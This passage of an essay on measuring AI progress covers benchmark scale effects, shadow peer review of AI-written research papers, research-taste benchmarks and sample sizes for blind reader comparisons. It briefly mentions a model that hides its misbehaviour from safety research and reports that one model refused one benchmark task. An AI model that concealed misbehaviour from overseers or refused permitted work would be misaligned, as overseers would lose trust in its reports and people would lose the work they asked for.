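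An acceleration can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose three models from successive Octobers score 130, 140 and 159. The yearly gain nearly doubles, from 10 points to 19. If we stretch the lower part of the scale and squeeze the upper part, the scores could become 130, 145 and 160. The models keep the same order, but both gains are now 15 points, so the acceleration disappears. A confidence interval like METR's is normally calculated with the scale fixed, so it covers noise in the scores but not uncertainty about the scale.

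Despite this objection, a higher index score is still decent evidence that a model is better, and the example needs a fairly heavy distortion to erase the effect completely. But the objection does make a measure in real units valuable as support. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A second of running time is the same for both models, but the speedups still don't show how much better Mythos Preview is at research.

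METR also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. This evidence depends less on the spacing of an index, because it compares the computing needed to reach the same level at different times. Most of the informative evidence is redacted, so readers can't tell how well it matched the 1.9.

### From tested work to untested work

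Even if everything so far is correct, a faster rise on the index may not mean faster progress in writing stories or advising clients. Toner raises the same problem from the developer's side by asking whether progress in automatically graded areas spills over into others.

The best reason to expect a connection is that benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI finds high correlations even between benchmarks from different subjects, which is why a single index can work. It offers two possible explanations. Models might have a general ability, as IQ researchers suggest people do, or companies might work on many subjects separately before each release, for example by buying training data for each one.

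If general ability drives the scores, a model that gets better at maths and code should also get better at plotting a story, even if nobody trained it to. If the scores depend on separate effort for each skill, fiction will improve when a company spends money on it. The index can't show whether fiction has improved.

Epoch AI has some evidence that models' ability is flexible. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has kept secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild large programs almost as well in rarer programming languages as in common ones. The small experiment by Yin and colleagues is consistent with this, since training on maths alone made a model better at open-ended requests, at least according to an LLM judge. But the secret puzzles and the programming tasks still test reasoning that a program can check. Epoch AI says it is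 less clear how far the gains extend to tasks that are harder to verify, though it considers it entirely possible that they carry over with little loss.

Anthropic's own coding work offers a test somewhat closer to open-ended tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This suggests that models can improve even when the instructions aren't exact. But these are still coding tasks, and even a program written from a vague request can usually be checked by running it, whereas readers may disagree about whether a story is good.

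The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two scores that rise over the years will correlate, just as a child's height correlates with her vocabulary. Comparing models of about the same age removes much of this effect. If the models that are best at code in such a comparison also tend to write the best stories, a shared ability becomes more plausible.

The choice of benchmarks is a further problem. Lee points out that most of them use self-contained tasks with easily verified results, and a factor drawn from such tasks describes what those tasks have in common. Suppose somebody adds a fiction benchmark to an index of 40 benchmarks of maths, code and factual knowledge. If fiction scores stay flat while scores on the other 40 rise, the program will give the fiction benchmark a very low value of a, which marks it as a poor measure of capability. The fiction scores will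 then barely affect the index, which will go on rising as before.

AI can be much better at one subject than another and still be improving at the same rate in both. In January 2026, METR (2026) compared time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. They were similar for software and maths, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If time horizons in both areas doubled every six months, computer use would trail by about three years. AI's ability to write fiction could also be low but improving just as fast, or it could be improving more slowly too. The index contains too little fiction to tell.

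The 1.9 is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster at work that somebody can specify and check. It also somewhat raises the odds of faster progress in writing and legal judgement, because they probably rely on some of the same abilities, but it doesn't justify applying the same number to them.

### Measures in hours and money

Benchmark scores are only one kind of evidence of research automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and recommends using them together because each has weaknesses. It notes that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

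Several of the proposed metrics have natural units. A company could record how its researchers divide their hours. If they spend less time writing code and more time checking what models have written, AI has probably taken over some of the work. The capital share is the part of research spending that goes on things like computing rather than people. It should rise as models replace researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company decided to train a larger model. Researcher headcount and how a company distributes its computing power are similarly ambiguous, though outsiders can estimate both from public sources.

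A randomised trial comparing people and AI on research tasks would give better evidence of cause, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take far more effort than a survey. Other metrics concern oversight: how often a company lets AI make high-stakes decisions, what its models are permitted to do, and how many errors reviewers initially missed. It would be worrying if AI made more high-stakes decisions while reviewers missed more errors, even if the capability index stayed flat. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the researchers suggest that companies could report them confidentially to governments or auditors.

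Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. They argue that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, particularly if a model hides its misbehaviour. A developer could then double its pace on a capability index while its safety research went no faster, and the index would look the same as if both had doubled. Asking safety and capabilities teams the same survey questions would be an easy first check, though it would have all the weaknesses of self-reports. Running the same trial with both groups would take more work, and somebody would still have to judge whether the safety research was good.

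## Testing open-ended research by expert judgement

Research has the same scoring problem as fiction and legal advice. Researchers usually handle it through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that getting an AI-written paper accepted wouldn't prove much. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, their kappa is 0.33, lower than the kappa for the two imaginary lawyers who graded memos. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit dozens and announce only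 the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had written a paper but not yet published it, gave an AI agent the paper's main question, and asked the researchers to grade the agent's answer. The agent couldn't look up their findings online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

### Two questions, six days

One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The researchers call the paper on this question the TabPFN paper, after a model of that kind.

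Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for graphics processors, and open access to the internet. It could delegate work to subagents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The researchers gave it five days, then extended this to six. They also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but otherwise did not intervene.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
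|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

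The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired machines that kept crashing, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Both graders thought the early hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own first ideas. Problems began when early tests of those ideas gave disappointing results. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper about why the idea didn't work. Both agents used less than half of their credit for running the model.

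The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Perhaps models can recognise good research before they can do it, just as Motwani and colleagues' small model could pick out the better of its own stories. But Kirgis and colleagues concede that, because both papers were bad, an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

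They also reran the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents. This agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real-world dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data, but it made no novel contribution either. The failure therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one company's model or one piece of software. But two questions are a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

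### Graders who knew the author

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. In the labelling experiment with short stories, the AI label had no detectable effect on average, but those readers had not written competing stories themselves.

The bias would have to be large to explain the result, because the personas paper needed two more points out of six to reach the upper half of the scale, and the TabPFN paper needed three. Anyone could also see some of the faults. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, whereas the human authors' paper had 15.

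For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated more than 90,000 research proposals with six language models. Experts then compared AI proposals with human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. They still rated the AI proposals lower, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked. But expected success is only the reviewers' prediction, and reviewers may distrust unfamiliar ideas whether they come from a person or an AI. The study makes it less likely that the AI label alone explains the rejections, but the experts may still have preferred their own approach.

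Several lead researchers on the shadow evaluation are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. The team recruited co-authors with other views and asked twelve of them for predictions before sharing any results. The median prediction was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The co-authors still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or couldn't abandon an idea.

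The pilot runs are more useful for thinking about progress. Kirgis and colleagues first tried both questions with the model's reasoning switched off. The agents skimmed the literature, finished early and wrote much worse papers, which the researchers didn't think were worth sending to the graders. With reasoning switched on, the papers were clearly better, but the graders rejected them, so an accept-or-reject scale would not have shown the improvement.

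### Time horizons and tasks that need judgement

METR's time horizon is a finer scale, though mainly for tasks with checkable answers. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

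The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person takes to do the task. One of METR's researchers warned in January 2026 that people often mistake a time horizon for how long a model can work independently. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person eight hours in twenty minutes, or fail at it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about one hour.

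The longest horizons are the least certain because few tasks are long enough to test them. In January, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but Lee reported in April that one model's estimate still ranged from 5 to 66 hours.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. Some other press accounts allow that some designs may have been "borderline-useful". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

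A few borderline designs wouldn't change what METR can do with today's models, but they would make progress easier to measure. If every model scores zero, nobody can fit a trend or tell whether this year's designs came closer than last year's. A borderline category would at least distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

The philosophy result shows that models are behind people at scoring arguments, but not whether they are catching up. More broadly, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at hard-to-score tasks as well. Their evidence comes from public models, unlike much of the evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

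### Judging an experiment by its result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores one kind of research judgement without asking anyone's opinion. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests only the last two, using eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts.

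1. The Researcher, which is the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words. It can't run any experiments itself.
2. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiment. It doesn't know whether the Researcher is a person or a model.
3. A program scores the result, and the Researcher sees this score along with the Coder's report.
4. The Researcher chooses the next experiment. The cycle stops when the experiments have used 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor, or after five days.
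5. The Researcher picks its official answer, and the program scores that answer on test data the Researcher has never seen.

A model that is poor at programming isn't penalised, because the same Coder works for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the expert baseline. They then calculated

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed / hours the model needed,

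where "hours" means processor time and both have to reach the same score. The score used is the final one of whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model gets there in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. To combine tasks, they take a geometric mean. With multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.5 on another, the combined figure is √(4 × 0.5) = 1.4.

Taste is partly checkable here because each choice of experiment affects a score that a program can calculate within hours. A researcher can choose from a practically unlimited number of experiments, and two experts may disagree about which looks most promising, but an experiment that looks foolish still gets full credit if it works.

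*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' preferences as the answer key. Models compared 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the choice of experienced researchers. Human researchers would agree with the key an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, 10 points better than guessing. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers, whose initial agreement was very low, because they then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The models had no such discussion.

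If most experts follow a mistaken research trend, a model that rejects it will lose points on TASTE and gain them on TasteVal. But unlike TasteVal, TASTE covers whether a project is worth doing at all.

### What the multiplier shows

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it therefore used experiments more efficiently than the best expert on each task. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, while a run with an expert cost $9,123, including salary. The multipliers varied widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

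The size of that trend depends on how the runs are scored. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. But the quality of the final answer relative to the expert's has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

Both can be true because progress on a task usually gets harder near the end. Suppose a model matches the expert's 40-hour score after 10 hours and finishes 10% above that score. Its successor matches the expert's score after 5 hours and finishes 15% above it. The compute multiplier has doubled from 4 to 8, while the final score has risen by less than 5%. A laboratory short of processors may care more about the multiplier, while one that wants the best possible result may care more about the final score.

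Experts still did some things better. The strongest ones repeated experiments to measure how much the results varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and was more likely to mistake noise for progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a language model sort 540 official answers into four classes: tuned versions of known recipes, new combinations of published parts, combinations with a part substantially modified, and inventions. It found no inventions. The experts' answers contained none either, with 20% tuned, 72% combined and 8% modified. A task that takes 40 processor hours and has a clear score may not require an invention.

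The tasks are deliberately easy to score, but real research rarely has a reliable score that rises as the work improves. To test how much this difference mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid both the scoring method and the scores for four of the tasks.

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the scores cut both multipliers by half or more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models were also at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the scores visible. Without them, both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. The older model mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

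### Fourteen requirements instead of one verdict

A researcher at MATS, an AI safety training programme, tried partial credit in a small experiment in 2026. The researcher asked twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the original experiment, a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels, which two debaters take turns revealing. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and each plans its moves with a search algorithm like those in game-playing programs.

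The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. GPT-3 soon lost track of the task. GPT-3.5 could define the network but not the rest. GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholder functions. o1 was the first model to build a real debate, in one of its three attempts. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards largely succeeded, and all three GPT-5.6 attempts did.

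Anyone who recorded only success or failure would have seen no progress for years and then a sudden jump. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, which came about three years before the verdict changed. Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern, because a model that meets each requirement with probability p, independently of the others, meets all 14 with probability p¹⁴.

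| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

A rise from 7 requirements met to 11 is a large improvement but barely changes the success rate, while a rise from 12.6 to 13.9 raises it by 64 percentage points. Real mistakes aren't independent, so the actual curve may be less steep.

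Partial credit can also mislead. Some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked almost right but lacked a minus sign on the dishonest debater's turns, so the two debaters cooperated instead of competing. Such an attempt may meet nearly every requirement and still be useless as a test of debate. The legal judgments in Nagl's Polish example had a similar problem. The verdict is a better measure of whether anyone can use the result, though counting the requirements met better shows how close a model has come.

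The MATS researcher also argues that this task would have seemed unsuitable for training with automatic rewards in 2023, because all the attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had almost nothing to reward. Once models produced partial solutions, a checker could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. The researcher concludes that some tasks that now look impossible to verify might become easier to score as models improve.

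That seems right for reproducing an experiment, where someone already knows what a correct answer contains, but it is much less clear for original research. Nguyen and Africa complained about poorly chosen data and hasty conclusions, and a list written in advance could hardly cover every good choice the agents might have made. The debate paper had also been public for years, so newer models may have learned from other people's reproductions of it. And the experiment covers only one task, with one person's list of requirements.

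### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor and two colleagues see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, which is a claim both that a gap exists and that it is widening. Their first evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended research is the shadow evaluation, which all three also worked on.

There is good evidence that models do worse when the goal is less clearly defined. The graders rejected Claude Opus 4.8's papers, but the same model had a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, when it took the TasteVal test as a Researcher. It may therefore have been about as efficient as the best experts when somebody else had chosen the problem and a program scored each attempt. METR's judgement tasks and the blinded review of research proposals also support this conclusion.

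There is much less evidence that the gap is growing. The shadow evaluation tested models from about the same time, so it can't show a trend. The accelerations Epoch AI found were mainly in programming and maths, and may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. If they don't, the gap would widen, but Epoch AI raised this possibility as a limitation of its data.

The TasteVal runs with hidden scores are the closest thing to a direct test. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0, the multiplier rose 8-fold with visible scores and about 9.5-fold with hidden ones. If progress depended heavily on having a score to optimize, the rise should have been clearly smaller when scores were hidden. Two models and four tasks can't establish much, and a hidden program still marked the final answer. But this result doesn't support a widening gap, and neither does METR's finding that models are improving at hard-to-score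 tasks.

The debate experiment supports the weaker conclusion that a run of failures can hide steady progress, but it can't show that this is happening in original research. A series of rejections could come from models that get closer to a publishable paper every year or from models that have stopped improving.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether gaps are measured as differences or ratios. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The difference between the two rates grew from 10 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of the shorter-task rate to the longer-task rate fell from 1.8 to 1.3. Comparisons of verifiable and open-ended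 tasks have the same ambiguity.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that being hard to check isn't the only thing that makes research work hard for agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though programmers can test that kind of code, at least in part.

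How much this matters for the speed of AI progress depends on how much AI research is open-ended. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the shadow evaluation, argues that any part of the work that stays slow will limit the overall speedup. But companies can make models cheaper and faster to run by pursuing measurable targets, which agents already do well at. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is of this kind and how much resembles the two open-ended questions they gave their agents.

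## How evaluators could measure a gain in writing or legal judgement

To find out whether a new model writes better stories or legal memos than last year's, an evaluator needs a standard for judging which text is better. Researchers have used very different standards.

| Standard | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written in advance | METR's coding tasks | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed |
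| Choices by recruited readers | Literary passages by AI and trained writers | Two groups of readers disagreed |
| Votes on a website | Reddit stories | People also vote for social reasons |
| A legal rule or a rubric | The car accident case, legal exam answers | Whoever writes it decides what a good answer is |
| The average human judge | Sentences by retired judges | The average may be wrong |
| Quality levels built into the texts | Legal work in three versions | The better versions were also longer |
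| The result of an experiment | TasteVal's research tasks | A program must be able to score the result |

Yang and colleagues built differences in quality into their legal texts because graders can agree and still be wrong, and a strong brief can lose in court. But someone still has to decide what makes one version better than another.

The most defensible way to compare AI work from two different years is probably to have the people it is for choose between samples without knowing which year each came from. Evaluators can check whether those people are reading carefully by building differences into the samples.

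### Question, prompts and references

The evaluator starts by stating which quality to measure and for which audience. The question might be which of two stories a subscriber to a literary magazine would rather have read, or which of two memos a company's chief lawyer would rather have before deciding whether to settle. The evaluator should publish the question, the number of comparisons and the planned analysis before collecting any verdicts, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for their study of literary passages. Otherwise the evaluator could ask about plot, style and originality and report only whichever improved.

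The prompts should come from people who commission writing or legal work, and neither model should have seen them. The evaluator draws the prompts at random and keeps those on which the models tie, since dropping them would inflate the win rate. Each model writes one text per prompt, with the same instructions and target length, and the evaluator uses that text even if it's poor.

Next year's model has to answer the same prompts as this year's, but by then the developer may have withdrawn this year's model. The evaluator can draw several years' prompts now, have this year's model answer all of them, and store its answers. The evaluator then tests each new model on one batch, and uses each batch only once because a company could train on any batch its model has been given.

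Professional writers or lawyers should answer some of the prompts given to the models, to show how close the models are to professional standards. Evaluators should collect this work soon, because human writing without AI is getting harder to find. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko ran the AI detector Pangram on articles in top law reviews, and it found AI-written content in 3.3% of the 2025 articles and 15.2% of the 2026 ones (Leiter Reports, *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)*, 2026).

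In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026) compared AI's short answers to legal questions with professors' answers. Sixteen professors of contract law wrote student-style questions and answered them, then compared anonymous pairs of answers. They preferred the AI answers in about three-quarters of 2,918 comparisons, according to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* reports that the professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of the human ones.

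The blind comparisons on 40 questions are strong evidence about short answers to students, but a memo for a client is longer and depends on the client's facts. To measure progress, evaluators would need to give the same questions to an older model and include its answers in the same blind comparisons.

### Blind reading by two panels

Readers see the two texts side by side in the same format, in random order, without knowing who wrote them. Length may have swayed the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' experiment, so the evaluator should compare texts of similar length or check whether the result holds among the pairs that happen to be similar in length.

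Removing the author's name doesn't always hide the author. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them by AI, and most could partly tell the two kinds apart. After readers choose the text they prefer, an evaluator can ask which one they think an AI wrote. If only the readers who guessed that a person wrote a professional's story prefer it, prejudice against AI may explain their preference. Readers comparing two AI models may also recognise the newer one.

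Evaluators need to report results from experts and intended readers separately, because the two can disagree as sharply as the two groups in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. Each panel must also provide enough comparisons on its own. Showing that the panels' win rates differ by five percentage points takes about 1,570 independent comparisons from each panel, twice as many as it takes to show that one panel's win rate is 55% rather than 50%.

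### Checking the readers

If a panel finds no difference between the old and new models, the models may be equally good or the readers may be careless. Planted pairs, in which one text is a copy of the other with a fault added, help to separate these explanations. The evaluator could replace one precedent in a sound memo with a case that doesn't support the argument, keeping the length the same. In the story about the dead father's house, the movers could take the desk away on the first page and the woman could still find the letter in it on the third. Some faults should be obvious and others subtle. If the panel misses most of the subtle ones, it probably can't detect a subtle improvement either.

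The evaluator also shows readers some pairs of stories twice, a few weeks apart and in the opposite order. Suppose a reader makes the same choice 70% of the time and her mistakes are random. She then picks the story she really prefers about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.70. If all readers were like her, a true preference of 60% would be measured as about 56%.

Tastes can also change, as some of Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained writers found. So in the second year, the evaluator mixes some of the first year's pairs in with the new ones. If readers chose the newer story in 60% of those pairs in the first year but only 50% in the second, readers' preferences have changed, and the two years' win rates aren't directly comparable. Detecting a shift of that size takes up to about 390 independent verdicts in each year.

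### How many comparisons

The number of comparisons depends mainly on how small a gain the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when readers have no preference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That chance is the study's power. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² = 1.96 / δ².

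The 1.96 in the brackets reflects the 5% risk, the 0.84 reflects the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. For a true win rate of 55%, δ is 0.05 and n is 784, and halving δ quadruples n.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power | Ratings for 80% power, with five per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 784 | 1,052 | 1,725 |
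| 60% | 196 | 263 | 431 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 | 192 |
| 69% | 54 | 73 | 119 |

The third column uses the rule n ≈ 2.63 / δ² from Lee's *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, gives almost the same number for a 65% win rate (114).

The last column is larger because five readers who judge the same two stories don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. If one story is plainly better, most of them will choose it, and the evaluator learns little about the models' other stories. With m ratings per pair and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

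1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

*Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, uses a factor of 1.3 for two related pairs with the same correlation. The factor was higher, from 2.4 to 12.4, in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which ran each programming task 13 times.

Reading two 1,400-word stories takes about 11 minutes at 250 words a minute. One rating for each of 784 pairs would take about 146 hours, while five ratings for each of 345 pairs would take about 322 hours. The second plan needs fewer than half as many stories, which helps if professionals have to write some of them. But even with unlimited readers for each pair, the study would need about 235 pairs (0.3 × 784). AI stories cost almost nothing to produce, so a comparison of old and new models should usually use more pairs and fewer readers for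 each. A smaller set of pairs with several ratings each is enough to measure how often readers agree.

Verdicts by the same reader are also correlated, because she may, for example, prefer short sentences in every piece she judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues allowed for this when calculating their margins of error, and the evaluator should do the same.

Many published comparisons are too small to detect the differences they look for. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 clear preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous AI answers. In 17.6% of these pairs, the win rate was within 10 points of an even split. The share was 41% on a similar site for code, where voters could see the programs run, so voters don't necessarily have a clear favourite even when they can see the work run.

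Lee's analysis also suggests that carefully choosing how to allocate verdicts among prompts won't help much when the difference between models is spread over all kinds of prompts, as it usually was. Curated prompts can make differences easier to detect, but the result then applies only to that kind of prompt. A study with 200 comparisons and a 53% win rate has a 95% interval from about 46% to 60%, so it doesn't show that the models are equal.

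### When a language model does the judging

An LLM judge could supply thousands of verdicts for less than a human panel would cost. Suppose readers prefer the new model's story in 60% of pairs, and the judge agrees with them 73% of the time whichever story they prefer. This was the best agreement that Fein and colleagues found between an unmodified LLM judge and Reddit votes. The judge reports

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 0.546.

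The first product is the new model's deserved wins, and the second is the wins it gets by mistake. The judge's mistakes make a gain of 10 points look like 4.6, and detecting it takes about 930 verdicts instead of 196. Because these mistakes are random and favour neither model, collecting more verdicts makes the gain detectable, but the reported win rate remains too low.

More verdicts can't correct a judge that favours one model. Suppose the judge likes long stories and the new model writes longer ones. The judge agrees with readers 83% of the time when they prefer the new story, but only 63% of the time when they prefer the old one. If the two models are equally good, the judge reports

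0.50 × 0.83 + 0.50 × 0.37 = 0.60.

The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 verdicts, and from 59% to 61% with 10,000. The extra verdicts only make the evaluator more confident in a gain that doesn't exist.

Human verdicts on some of the same pairs can correct this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978:

true win rate = (reported win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

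Here q₁ is how often the judge agrees with readers who prefer the new story, and q₀ is how often it agrees with those who prefer the old one. For the judge biased towards long stories, the result is (0.60 + 0.63 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.50, so the false gain disappears. For the unbiased judge, the formula turns 54.6% back into 60%.

The evaluator must estimate q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of human verdicts, and the division magnifies any error in those estimates. If the judge is equally accurate in both directions, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time before this method can beat using the same human verdicts alone. At 73% accuracy, for two closely matched models, 500 human verdicts used for the correction give about as much precision as 134 used directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found that none of seven LLM judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena data, though GPT-4.1-mini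 was good enough on another benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference is another method. It measures the judge's average error on the human-rated pairs and subtracts it, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all pairs − (judge's win rate on the human-rated pairs − readers' win rate on those pairs).

If the judge gives the new model 60% overall, and 61% on a subset where readers gave it 52%, the corrected figure is 60 − (61 − 52) = 51%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents measuring the judge's bias in this way as an alternative to building better judges.

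A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they add little. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), this should never do worse than human verdicts alone in large samples. It can do worse when there are very few human verdicts, and the paper's software requires at least 15. The benefit grows with the judge's accuracy. For evenly matched models and unlimited LLM verdicts, 500 human verdicts become as informative as about 630 with an unbiased judge that is right 73% of the time, and about 1,400 with one that is right 90% of the time.

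The human-rated pairs must resemble the pairs the evaluator wants to score. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that one automatic method picked the better of two AI stories 94% of the time, but only 54% when one of the stories was by a person. A correction based on AI pairs would therefore fail in a comparison with professional writers. It could also fail for next year's model if that model has learned a style the judge scores highly, so human readers need to rate some of every new model's stories.

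### Four small gains in a row

Suppose that in each of four years the new model beats its predecessor 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply:

(0.55 / 0.45)⁴ = 2.23, and 2.23 / (1 + 2.23) = 0.69.

The latest model should therefore beat the original 69% of the time. The evaluator can test this forecast by comparing the latest model's stories with the stored ones. That takes about 54 independent comparisons, whereas each 55% step takes 784.

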